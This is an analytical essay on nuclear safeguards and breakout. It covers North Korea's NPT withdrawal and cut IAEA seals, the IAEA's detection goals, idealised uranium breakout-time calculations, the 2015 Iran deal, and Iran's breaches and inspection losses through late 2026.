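North Korea argued that it had already given nearly all of the three months' notice that the NPT requires. It gave notice in March 1993, declared a "moratorium" one day before the three months were up, and lifted the moratorium almost ten years later, so by its count only one day remained. The IAEA's *Rapport du Directeur général sur la mise en œuvre de la résolution* (2003) rejected this argument. The NPT has no provision for suspending a notice, and the 1986 Vienna Convention on the law of treaties only provides for revoking one. On this view, the 1993 suspension had cancelled the notice, and North Korea owed the other parties a new three months' notice and an account of the current events that justified leaving. But the report also acknowledged that interpreting the NPT was up to its parties, and the IAEA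 is not one of them.

The IAEA's argument seems the better one. The notice period is meant to give other states time to respond, and it would not do that if a state could suspend its notice with a day to go and resume it whenever it liked. The reasons for leaving were also out of date, since the 1993 notice complained about a military exercise held that year and about the IAEA's inspectors (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005). North Korea's statement of January 2003 did have newer grievances, including what it described as a hostile US policy and the latest IAEA resolutions, so the country might have been able to write a valid notice if it had been willing to wait.

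The American Society of International Law's note *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* quotes the clause under which the safeguards agreement lasts only as long as North Korea is a party to the treaty. If the withdrawal was valid, the inspectors lost their right to monitor most of Yongbyon. An older agreement from 1977 would still have covered two research facilities, but not the plutonium reactor or the reprocessing plant.

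No one with the authority to decide whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid did so. In April 2003, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* noted that the depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official records, had issued no statement on the question. VOA reported the same month that Japan still considered North Korea bound by the treaty because Pyongyang had not followed the withdrawal procedure. Five years later, the IAEA's director general told his Board that he had still received no guidance from the treaty's parties on North Korea's status.

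The dispute did not affect the evidence from December, because North Korea cut the seals three weeks before it announced its withdrawal. At that time it claimed only a "unique status", neither fully in the treaty nor out of it. It said that it had gained this status by suspending an earlier withdrawal, and that the status limited what inspectors could demand. A statement from February 2003 in the Acronym Institute's collection calls that position "legally untenable".

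### From concern to sanctions

The IAEA's Board referred North Korea to the Security Council on 12 February 2003. The Council passed the referral to its experts and discussed it on 9 April. It expressed "concern" and said it would keep following developments.

The missing notice probably doesn't explain this weak response. Article X should have given the Council three months, and North Korea left it one day. But the Council took 89 days to express concern. If North Korea had given proper notice on 10 January, the Council, moving at the same pace, would have reached that point one day before the notice expired. A deadline might have made it move faster. In 1993 it acted within two months of the notice, but it only called on North Korea to comply, and talks with the United States produced the suspension of the withdrawal.

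During those months several governments preferred negotiation. In January 2003 Russia's foreign minister wrote to the IAEA that active diplomacy was showing some positive results and that nobody should disturb it. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*, a US State Department official said that same month that the intelligence community believed North Korea already had one or two weapons, made from plutonium produced before the Agreed Framework. If that was right, threatening North Korea with force had already become more dangerous because of plutonium that the seals had never covered.

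North Korea may not have expected much of a penalty. RFE/RL described the announcement as familiar brinkmanship, since a similar threat in 1993 and 1994 had ended with concessions on energy supplies. North Korea could reasonably have expected another offer. Talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea began in August 2003, and in a joint statement in September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes in exchange for economic and security guarantees.

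Meanwhile, North Korea kept producing plutonium. It said that it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods by the end of June 2003 and was using the plutonium to strengthen its nuclear deterrent. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, each reprocessing campaign that North Korea announced took about five months, so this one would have started around the end of January, a few weeks after the inspectors left. North Korea unloaded a second set of about 8,000 rods from the reactor in April 2005 and reportedly reprocessed them between June and October.

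On 9 October 2006 North Korea announced its first nuclear test. Five days later, and almost three years and ten months after the first seal was cut, the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal. That wording avoided saying whether the withdrawal had been valid. By then the seals were irrelevant to the response, because the Council was reacting to the test.

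Sanctions did not reverse the breakout either. The UN *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011) conceded that sanctions had "clearly not stopped" the nuclear programme.

### Seals on, seals off again

In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down and seal Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors returned in July. This time the arrangement did not include accounting for or verifying nuclear material. Inspectors could seal and watch the plants, but they had no access to the plutonium North Korea had already separated. They also found that the reprocessing plant now had equipment for turning plutonium oxide into metal, the last step before shaping it for a weapon.

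In September 2008 North Korea asked the IAEA to remove the seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant. It barred inspectors from Yongbyon on 9 October and let them back in on 13 October. On 14 April 2009, after the Security Council condemned its rocket launch, North Korea ended all cooperation with the IAEA. The next day the inspectors themselves removed the remaining seals and switched off the cameras, and they left the country on 16 April.

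| | Freeze of 1994 | Freeze of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | About eight years | About 21 months |
| Reprocessing during the freeze, according to the IAEA | None | None |
| How the seals came off | North Korea cut them | Inspectors removed them at North Korea's request |
| Reprocessing afterwards, according to North Korea | Complete by the end of June 2003 | Begun by 25 April 2009, complete by the end of August |
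| Next announced nuclear test | October 2006 | 25 May 2009 |

The second freeze failed much like the first, only faster, and tamper evidence played even less of a part. Nobody needed to check the seals for tampering because the inspectors had removed them themselves. North Korea announced new reprocessing ten days later and carried out its next nuclear test a month after that. The test cannot have depended on the new plutonium, because North Korea still had a stock from earlier reprocessing.

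### The route without seals

The seals at Yongbyon could show whether North Korea was using its declared plutonium plants, but not whether it was enriching uranium somewhere else. Reaching the forbidden goal through secret facilities while the declared ones stay compliant is called a sneak-out. In 2002, the US accused North Korea of attempting one.

Some of the best evidence came from Libya, which told the IAEA in 2003 that it had bought cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment centrifuges process, from a clandestine supply network. The IAEA traced the cylinders through North Korea and concluded that the natural uranium in the largest one, which reached Libya in February 2001, very likely came from there. If so, North Korea could make the gas before 2001 at an undeclared plant, while inspectors were living at Yongbyon and every frozen facility was in order. The finding does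 not prove that North Korea was already enriching uranium.

In November 2010, North Korea revealed its enrichment programme by showing visitors, including the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. Officials said they had started building it in April 2009, immediately after the inspectors left. The hall was inside the Yongbyon fuel factory, one of the plants that the IAEA had monitored in both freezes. So the inspectors prevented North Korea from using that building while they were there, but it could go on buying equipment and learning to use it elsewhere. The IAEA found that the layout broadly matched a design circulated through the same supply network, but could not confirm that the centrifuges were working.

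### Did the freeze fail, or did the response?

The case that the freeze failed starts with the fact that North Korea has the bomb. The Agreed Framework left the spent fuel in the country, next to a plant that could process it in about five months, and never settled how much plutonium North Korea had hidden. It also gave North Korea oil and the promise of reactors while a second route to the bomb was probably already under way. Someone who takes this view can argue that the seals created a false sense of security, because governments that could see Yongbyon was quiet had less reason to worry about the rest of the country.

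The other reading is that the freeze delayed North Korea's plutonium production and that other states failed to act on the warning they got when it ended. In 1994 North Korea had 8,000 freshly unloaded rods and a reprocessing plant. Without a freeze it could have extracted the plutonium that year or the next, instead of in 2003. After the restart, the reactor took about two years to produce its next load of rods, so at that pace it could have produced up to four more loads during the eight years it was idle. The larger reactors would have added far more. These figures are rough, and North Korea might have run its plants less efficiently or negotiated a different deal.

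The second reading fits the evidence on the seals better. Monitoring was supposed to establish whether the frozen plants stayed frozen, and it did. When the freeze ended, governments learned of it at once and had about half a year to respond while North Korea was still processing the rods. They may have had no good options, but a better seal would not have given them any.

Less material behind the seals might have helped. If North Korea had shipped the rods abroad in the 1990s, it could still have expelled the inspectors in December 2002, but it would have had only whatever plutonium it had hidden earlier. To get another 8,000 rods, it would have had to run the reactor until about 2005, and then reprocess them. Even with the same seals, its next batch of plutonium would have come more than two years after it cut them.

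## How early must a breach be seen for the warning to be useful?

The cut seals at Yongbyon gave other governments a prompt warning but only about half a year to act on it. Timely detection means detecting a breach early enough for others to act before the violator has what it wants. For a state that breaks out with declared material and plants, this comes down to three lengths of time:

time to detect + time to decide and act < breakout time

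Breakout time is the time between deciding to break the rules with declared assets and achieving the forbidden result. Seals, cameras and inspectors can shorten only the time it takes to detect the breach. In North Korea, detection took less than a day, but other governments took far longer to decide how to respond than North Korea took to reprocess the fuel.

A 2015 agreement was meant to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to get enough uranium for a bomb, at about a year. By 2023 a senior American official put it at 12 days, although inspectors were still visiting Iran's enrichment plants and measuring its uranium.

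### What the IAEA means by timely

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for the safeguards agreements that NPT members sign. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes its central objective, which is to detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, the words "for purposes unknown" mean that inspectors who find material missing don't have to work out what the state wanted it for, which could take months.

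A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. In the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, it is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are larger than what ends up in a weapon.

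The IAEA then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else, and they leave out transport and final assembly. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA used them to set goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion:

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
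|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA wanted detection times to roughly match conversion times, but every goal is at or above the upper end of the conversion-time range. By these estimates, a state that removed 25 kg of weapons-grade metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the inspectors came back. The goals applied to states where the IAEA had not ruled out secret nuclear work, and it could accept longer ones elsewhere. Even so, Roberts notes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency lacks the resources to meet its goals at every facility,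 and finds little evidence that it has ever prevented a diversion in time.

Detection can also take longer than the interval between inspections. The 2001 glossary lists a seal that is missing or shows signs of tampering as a possible anomaly, which might result from diversion and which inspectors still have to explain. The IAEA also plans its sampling to give either a 90% or a 20% chance of finding a diversion. If monthly inspections each have an independent 20% chance, inspectors need four of them for a better than even chance of finding the diversion.

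These conversion times apply to a violator who wants to hide. The IAEA assumed the state would plan for a high probability of success and "minimal risk of discovery" until it had made at least one bomb. That assumption is sensible for deciding how often to inspect. But if a state expels the inspectors, the interval between their visits no longer matters, and the only time left to respond is what remains of the breakout after the announcement.

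### How to work out breakout time for uranium

For uranium, breakout time usually means the time needed to produce one significant quantity at about 90% enrichment, the level generally used in weapons. A significant quantity is 27.8 kg of this uranium, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride gas so that the heavier isotope drifts outwards. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so plants connect centrifuges in chains called cascades.

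Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). If P is the mass of the product, F the mass of the uranium fed in and W the mass of the depleted waste, the work is

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where p, w and f are the enrichment levels of the three, and V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)). The feed follows from the fact that no uranium-235 disappears: F = P × (p − w) ÷ (f − w), and W = F − P.

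Suppose the feed is already at 60% and the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Then F is 27.8 × 0.897 ÷ 0.597, or about 41.8 kg, which leaves 14 kg of waste. The work is 27.8 × 1.758 + 14 × 5.771 − 41.8 × 0.081, or about 126 SWU. Dividing the work by the plant's annual capacity gives the time. The table gives times for a plant with a capacity of 4,500 SWU a year, about what 5,000 IR-1s, Iran's oldest centrifuges, could manage if each delivered 0.9 SWU a year.

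| Enrichment of the starting stock | Uranium needed | Work to reach 90% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 5 months |
| 5% | 530 kg | 1,540 SWU | 4 months |
| 20% | 126 kg | 510 SWU | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 10 days |

A state with uranium enriched to 60% has already done almost 98% of the work needed to reach 90%, even though 60 is only two thirds of 90. Centrifuges enrich uranium by removing uranium-238, and they remove most of it at low enrichment levels. Each kilogram of uranium-235 comes with about 140 kg of uranium-238 in natural uranium, but with only 4 kg at 20% and two thirds of a kilogram at 60%, when the plant has very little material left to process.

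Doubling the number of centrifuges halves the time needed. A richer uranium stock requires less enrichment work, but a stock too small for a whole bomb forces the state to make up the difference from natural uranium, which is the slowest route. A state with plenty of 60% uranium can also reduce the work by using more feed. If it discards waste at 20% enrichment instead of 0.3%, it needs about 49 kg of feed instead of 42 kg, but only half the work.

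These idealised figures don't account for breakdowns or for the time a plant needs to reconnect its cascades and start them up. Published estimates for Iran differ mainly because analysts make different assumptions about these factors.

### How the 2015 agreement bought a year

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015, limited all three inputs. A White House summary from April 2015 put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and set the aim of extending it to at least a year for at least ten years.

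Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment, all of them IR-1s, for ten years. It had been running about 10,000 and had installed about 19,000. It also agreed that for 15 years it would not enrich uranium beyond 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level. It had previously held roughly ten tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The 300 kg contains about 203 kg of uranium, just over a quarter of what one bomb would need.

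We can use the same formula to calculate what each limit contributed, again assuming 0.9 SWU per machine, waste at 0.3% and enough natural uranium to make up any shortfall.

| Limits in force | Time to one bomb's worth of uranium |
|---|---|
| None: 10,000 centrifuges and a large stock at 3.67% | 2.6 months |
| Only the centrifuge limit | 5 months |
| Only the stock limit | 6 months |
| Both | 11.6 months |
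| Both, but with the 203 kg of uranium enriched to 20% | 6 weeks |

The first and fourth rows are close to the official figures of two to three months and one year, which suggests that the simple model isn't far off. Neither limit alone would have achieved a year. The limit on enrichment was just as necessary, because without it Iran could have obeyed the other two and still been six weeks from a bomb's worth of uranium, as the last row shows.

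The agreement also avoided the weakness of the North Korean freeze, which had left the spent fuel next to the plant that could process it. Iran would rebuild its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak so that it produced less plutonium, and would send the reactor's spent fuel abroad.

Monitoring shortened the time needed to detect a breakout. Inspectors could visit the Natanz enrichment plant daily, instruments there measured enrichment levels continuously, and electronic seals reported their status to inspectors. The IAEA also watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts. A breakout at Natanz would therefore probably have been detected within days, leaving other governments most of a year to respond. That would have been ample time for the Security Council to express concern, which took 89 days in the case of North Korea in 2003, but far too little for it to impose sanctions, which took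 three years and ten months.

Breakout time covers only declared plants, so it would not have helped against a secret one. The agreement therefore required monitoring of centrifuge parts and uranium from their source.

### Four years of open breaches

In May 2018 President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement and began restoring sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits. A year later Iran announced that it would stop observing those limits in stages. It argued that the agreement allowed this once sanctions returned, and said it would reverse the steps if it got the promised economic relief.

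Iran took the main steps away from the 2015 nuclear deal openly. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300 kg limit on its stockpile of enriched uranium and then the 3.67% limit on enrichment. That November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and in January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on the number of centrifuges. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% in April.

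Monitoring also shrank. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran stopped carrying out all its nuclear commitments under the 2015 agreement on 23 February 2021. From then on it kept the data from the enrichment monitors and electronic seals to itself, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops. Cameras in the workshops kept recording for a while, but Iran held the recordings. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras and other equipment installed under the agreement.

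Iran's older safeguards agreement, signed as a member of the NPT, still applied. Inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants and measure the stock, and more than 40 other cameras stayed in place. Every few months the IAEA published how much uranium Iran had at each enrichment level. Inspections took place almost daily before the attacks of June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA believed Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the remaining 8 kg was an estimate.

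Inspectors knew, to within a few kilograms, how large this part of the declared stock was, but other governments had almost no time left to act on that knowledge. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran would need about 12 days to produce one bomb's worth of material, compared with about 12 months in 2018. In the table above, even a plant of roughly the size that the 2015 agreement allowed needs only ten days if it starts with material enriched to 60%. Iran had many more machines than that by 2023, including better ones, but the richer stock alone would have cut the time from months to days.

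The IAEA's goal of detecting a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month was too slow when the breakout time was 12 days. Inspectors' near-daily visits were much more frequent than the goal required and would probably have revealed a breakout within a day or two. Governments would then have had about ten days to confirm what was happening, agree on a response and carry it out. Only a military operation prepared in advance seems likely to have worked that quickly.

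A state that has enough material still has to build the bomb. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US military officer, estimated that Iran would need several more months to do so. Counting that time would extend the warning from days to months, but the added months would be harder to use. Enrichment takes place in large halls that other states know about, but 28 kg of uranium fits in a car, and the remaining work can go on in workshops that nobody outside has seen. A government that wants to stop the bomb would first have to find the material.

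Another objection, that no sensible government would give up all its protection for a single bomb, had some force in 2015. But by June 2025, Iran had enough 60% enriched uranium for about ten weapons if it enriched the material further. Shafaq News reported this from an IAEA document seen by Reuters, and dividing the 440.9 kg stock by 42 kg per weapon gives about the same number.

In another sense, the warning came very early. Iran exceeded the first limit in July 2019, when it was still close to a year from a bomb's worth of uranium, and almost six years before anyone bombed its plants. The limits gave a much earlier warning than a cut seal would have. But each breach was too small to justify a drastic response on its own, and the government that had pressed hardest for the limits had already left the agreement. Talks to restore it began in 2021 and failed. Because Iran moved in steps, other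 states had years of warning but no single moment when they clearly had to act.

### What the strikes did to the evidence

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly because it had not explained traces of undeclared nuclear material at several sites. The same day, Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked Iran the next morning, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

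A breakout time of days gives governments a reason to attack before a breakout begins, because afterwards they may be too late. This may have influenced the timing of Israel's attack on Iran, although Israel had opposed Iran's enrichment programme for decades and had other motives. The attack was not a response to a cut seal, and the IAEA had not reported that Iran was moving its declared stock towards weapons.

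When the attacks began, the IAEA stopped the inspections that had kept track of the stock, and it had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. At the end of that month the IAEA reminded Iran of the agency's one-month goal for verifying highly enriched uranium and said that verification was overdue. Inspectors returned to a few undamaged facilities later in 2025, under an arrangement signed in Cairo that September, but did not get into any of the bombed ones. Iran ended the Cairo arrangement in November, on the day the IAEA's Board passed another resolution against Iran. By then European governments had also used the 2015 agreement's snapback clause to restore UN sanctions.

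The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to the IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency could no longer give any information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. In February, satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused.

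Seals and cameras exist largely to preserve what inspectors call "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where material has been since they last measured it. Once that record is broken, an intact seal on a cylinder in a bombed building proves only that nobody opened that cylinder. The IAEA would have to measure the whole stock again, and if it found less than 440.9 kg, it could have trouble telling whether the missing uranium had been diverted or lost in the bombing.

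The strikes reduced Iran's capacity. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the enrichment plants that inspectors used to visit as destroyed or badly damaged. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there were no signs that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. With fewer centrifuges, a breakout would take longer, but nobody outside Iran can now say how long because two of the three inputs to the calculation are missing. The IAEA has no current count of Iran's centrifuges and doesn't know how much of its enriched uranium survived. It knows only that the richest part was at 60% when inspectors last saw it.

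### The state of inspections in late 2026

In September 2026 the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) called the move largely symbolic, since Russia and China had voted against it and can veto sanctions. The referral came almost 15 months after the Board found Iran in breach, a delay more than thirty times as long as Kahl's 12 days.

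The IAEA issued a new report on 13 November. The Business Times reported that inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant twice in the previous three months but no other site, and that they could not locate the 440.9 kg or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Grossi could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The report also said the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan enrichment plant, which Iran had declared 17 months earlier and inspectors had still never seen, according to Reuters. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

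Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while it is under threat of attack, and its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, and both rounds of strikes did follow IAEA findings. Whether or not the accusation is fair, the accurate records that allow other states to respond quickly also help them choose targets, so a state that expects an attack has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it has diverted nothing.

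Iran would need more time to break out if it gave up its 60% uranium. Russia has offered to take custody of it, and Iran's foreign ministry said in October that it was considering the offer, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. Iran's next-richest uranium, 184.1 kg enriched up to 20%, would be enough for only one bomb and would need about four times as much work per bomb. But inspectors would first have to account for the whole stock of 60% uranium before anyone could be sure that Iran had handed over everything.

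Iranian politicians have moved closer to leaving the NPT. In September a member of parliament said that a withdrawal bill was awaiting the speaker's approval for debate (Mehr News Agency, *NPT withdrawal bill submitted to parliament presiding board*). In November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said that parliament would urgently pass such a law once the state had decided to leave (Vestnik Kavkaza, *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). Another senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). Legislators have made similar threats for years, and they don't decide whether Iran leaves. In October the foreign ministry said that Iran would keep to its obligations for as long as it remained a member.

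If Iran did give notice and waited out the treaty's three-month notice period, other states would have more time than North Korea allowed them in 2003. In 2015, three months would have covered only a quarter of Iran's breakout time. Starting from uranium enriched to 60%, about 560 of Iran's oldest centrifuges, which would fit in one modest hall, could produce a bomb's worth in three months. The IAEA has not been inside any of Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it cannot say whether Iran has such a hall.

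## When does a state cheat in secret, and when in the open?

If Iran has a hidden centrifuge hall, it could enrich uranium for a bomb there in secret. It could also leave the NPT and work openly with whatever survived the bombing. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described intense debate over the nuclear question among Iranians and in the country's power circles. It also suggested that the US midterm elections had made another full-scale American and Israeli attack less likely for now. That would help an open breakout more than a secret one, because an open breakout depends on nobody stopping it in time rather than on nobody finding it.

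### Sneak-out, open breakout and creep-out

Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, describes what he calls creep-out, a slower alternative to sneak-out and open breakout in which a state gradually expands production at its inspected plants. Each breach is too minor for other states to punish heavily, but together they bring the state close enough to a bomb to finish one quickly later, either openly or at a secret site.

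| | Sneak-out | Open breakout | Creep-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years, because the state must first build secret plants | Days to about a year, depending on declared stocks and plants | Years, but each step shortens a later breakout |
| Scale | Usually small, because large plants are hard to hide | Everything the state has declared | The whole declared programme, which keeps growing |
| Exposure to attack before completion | Low until somebody finds the site, then high | High from the first day to the last | Low at each step, but rising as breakout time shrinks |
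| Diplomatic cost | None until discovery, then heavy | Immediate | Modest and spread over years |
| Deniability | Good until discovery | None | Partial, because the state can blame a technical problem or another state's conduct |

Secrecy limits the size of a programme. In *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (Washington Institute, 2015), Eisenstadt expected any future secret plant in Iran to be small, inconspicuous and slow. Fordow, which Iran began in secret, had room for 3,000 centrifuges, and he estimated its potential output at one or two bombs a year. At 0.9 SWU per machine, a plant of that size could make about 1.4 bombs a year from uranium already enriched to 3.67%, but only half a bomb from natural uranium. A small secret plant is therefore much more useful if the state can supply it from its declared stock, though the state then has to get that uranium past the inspectors. Eisenstadt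 thought inspectors would probably notice a large diversion, so seals on the declared stock also hinder a sneak-out.

Creep-out relies on breaches too small to justify the large penalties available. Gary Gambill's *Nuclear Creepout*, published by the Middle East Forum and written the week after Iran and the six powers concluded their 2015 agreement, describes how it might work. Iran had to sell or dilute any low-enriched uranium above the 300 kg limit. Suppose that delays in shipping or processing left an extra 100 kg within its reach most of the time, and 200 kg during a truck drivers' strike. Gambill doubted that anyone would cancel the agreement over this, and the only sanctions penalty it allowed was restoring UN sanctions. But an open breakout that started at one of these peaks would take about a month less. In the simple model that gives 11.6 months for the 2015 limits, an extra 200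 kg saves a little over a month and a half.

Gambill expected Iran to do this while it enjoyed the agreement's rewards. Iran committed its main breaches openly, after the United States had restored sanctions, but they were as hard to punish as he had predicted.

### Why a careful violator avoids declared sites

James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (2014) while negotiators were deadlocked over how many centrifuges Iran could keep. He thought governments were worrying about the wrong route to a bomb. Inspectors monitor declared sites so well, he argued, that they would probably notice if a state removed even a small quantity of enriched uranium, whereas secret enrichment plants are harder to find. He concluded that a rational violator would build a secret plant.

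Acton supported this with the six states that the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All of them had hidden nuclear work that they should have reported, and none had diverted declared material while inspectors were watching it. He concluded that the United States should make concessions on centrifuge numbers in return for better tools for finding secret plants. Iran could, for example, let inspectors take environmental samples in any publicly accessible place and interview scientists without minders.

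*Iran Ain’t Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal* (Acton, 2015), written after the negotiators reached a deal, compares three options for Iranian leaders who had decided to cheat. They could renounce their commitments and expel the inspectors. Acton wrote that no verification system could prevent this, but the threat of an American attack could almost certainly deter it. They could use their declared plants and material, but inspectors would probably notice quickly. Or they could run a secret programme, which might look like the best option because small enrichment plants are hard to detect.

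Acton therefore judged the agreement mainly by how well it guarded against sneak-out. Critics objected that Iran could keep inspectors out of a suspect site for up to 24 days. Acton replied that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. The IAEA found nuclear material at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran and at the site of Syria's bombed reactor, even though Iran and Syria had tried to clean them. It is harder for inspectors to work out which building to search. Monitoring uranium ore concentrate, centrifuge parts and imports would force a secret programme to obtain its own supplies, and each purchase would give foreign intelligence another chance to notice it. Acton acknowledged that inspectors could still miss a small plant.

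Acton's argument is convincing for a state that fears discovery, and it means better seals at declared sites may push cheating elsewhere. It applies less to a state that doesn't take the threat of attack seriously, because Acton relied on that threat to prevent an open break. Iran's later conduct fits the argument only partly, since Iran built up its 60% uranium gradually at declared sites.

### Hiding from attack

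Gambill argues instead that a state builds a bomb in secret less to avoid detection than to make the work harder for others to stop. Similarly, someone who hides a printing press from the police wants to keep printing, and may not mind if the neighbours know. On this view, a state that nobody can attack or strangle economically has less need for secrecy.

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang makes the fear of outside intervention central to his theory of how states pursue nuclear weapons. In his theory, states strong enough to withstand military and economic pressure "sprint" openly, while weaker ones hide or find a powerful protector. Other states "hedge" by developing the ability to build a bomb without building one. Shaw's review of the book, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (2022), explains that Narang expects most future proliferators to hide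 because most of them are vulnerable.

MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, an article based on an interview with Narang, lists six sprinters, all of which got the bomb: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India. But only one of the ten states that tried to build it in secret, South Africa, succeeded, according to Switzer's 2024 review, *Seeking The Bomb*. This doesn't show that an open sprint is the better strategy. Strong states can sprint because others can't stop them, so they would probably have succeeded in secret too. None of the six had to break out of the NPT, because none had a treaty obligation not to build the bomb when it did so.

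Narang puts North Korea among the states with a protector. He argues that China could have stopped the programme but preferred a nuclear-armed North Korea to the alternatives. China's protection may help explain why North Korea was willing to cut the seals openly, although North Korea also had artillery within range of Seoul and possibly one or two bombs.

Switzer regards Narang's theory as a useful rule of thumb, not a testable model, and points out that a state goes by whether it believes a protector will help, whatever a treaty says. MIT reports that Narang's model correctly predicts more than 85% of the historical cases, but he built it knowing how those cases had turned out.

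### Who hid, and how much that proves

Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme alongside research reactors that the IAEA inspected. In November 1990 inspectors found no breach, according to the London Review of Books (1991). After the Gulf War they established that nobody had diverted the declared fuel, so the seals had worked. But the secret programme would have produced large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. Inspectors uncovered it only because Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council had given them exceptional powers. Even then Iraq hid or destroyed evidence, and it did not admit until October 1991 that it had built its Al Atheer site partly for weapons work, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

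Libya received help from a supply network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which operated for more than a decade before anyone began to dismantle it. Syria built a reactor above ground to a North Korean design, and Israeli jets bombed it in 2007. Narang told MIT that the reactor had been within weeks of completion. He said leaders who hide nuclear programmes often expect that being discovered would end the programme but not their rule. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, was still in power when Narang spoke in 2022.

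Iran was twice caught building nuclear facilities in secret. When others exposed its programme in August 2002, it was running a secret facility in Tehran and building two more, including an underground plant at Natanz with space for 50,000 centrifuges. Eisenstadt believes that this exposure, together with fear of an American attack after the invasion of Iraq, led Iran to halt most of its weapons work in October 2003. But in 2006 Iran resumed tunnelling into the mountain at Fordow, and it didn't declare the plant until September 2009, when Western governments were about to reveal it. The Algemeiner's *Damning IAEA Report Spells Out Past Secret Nuclear Activities in Iran* reports an IAEA conclusion that three other secret sites had also been part of an undeclared nuclear programme.

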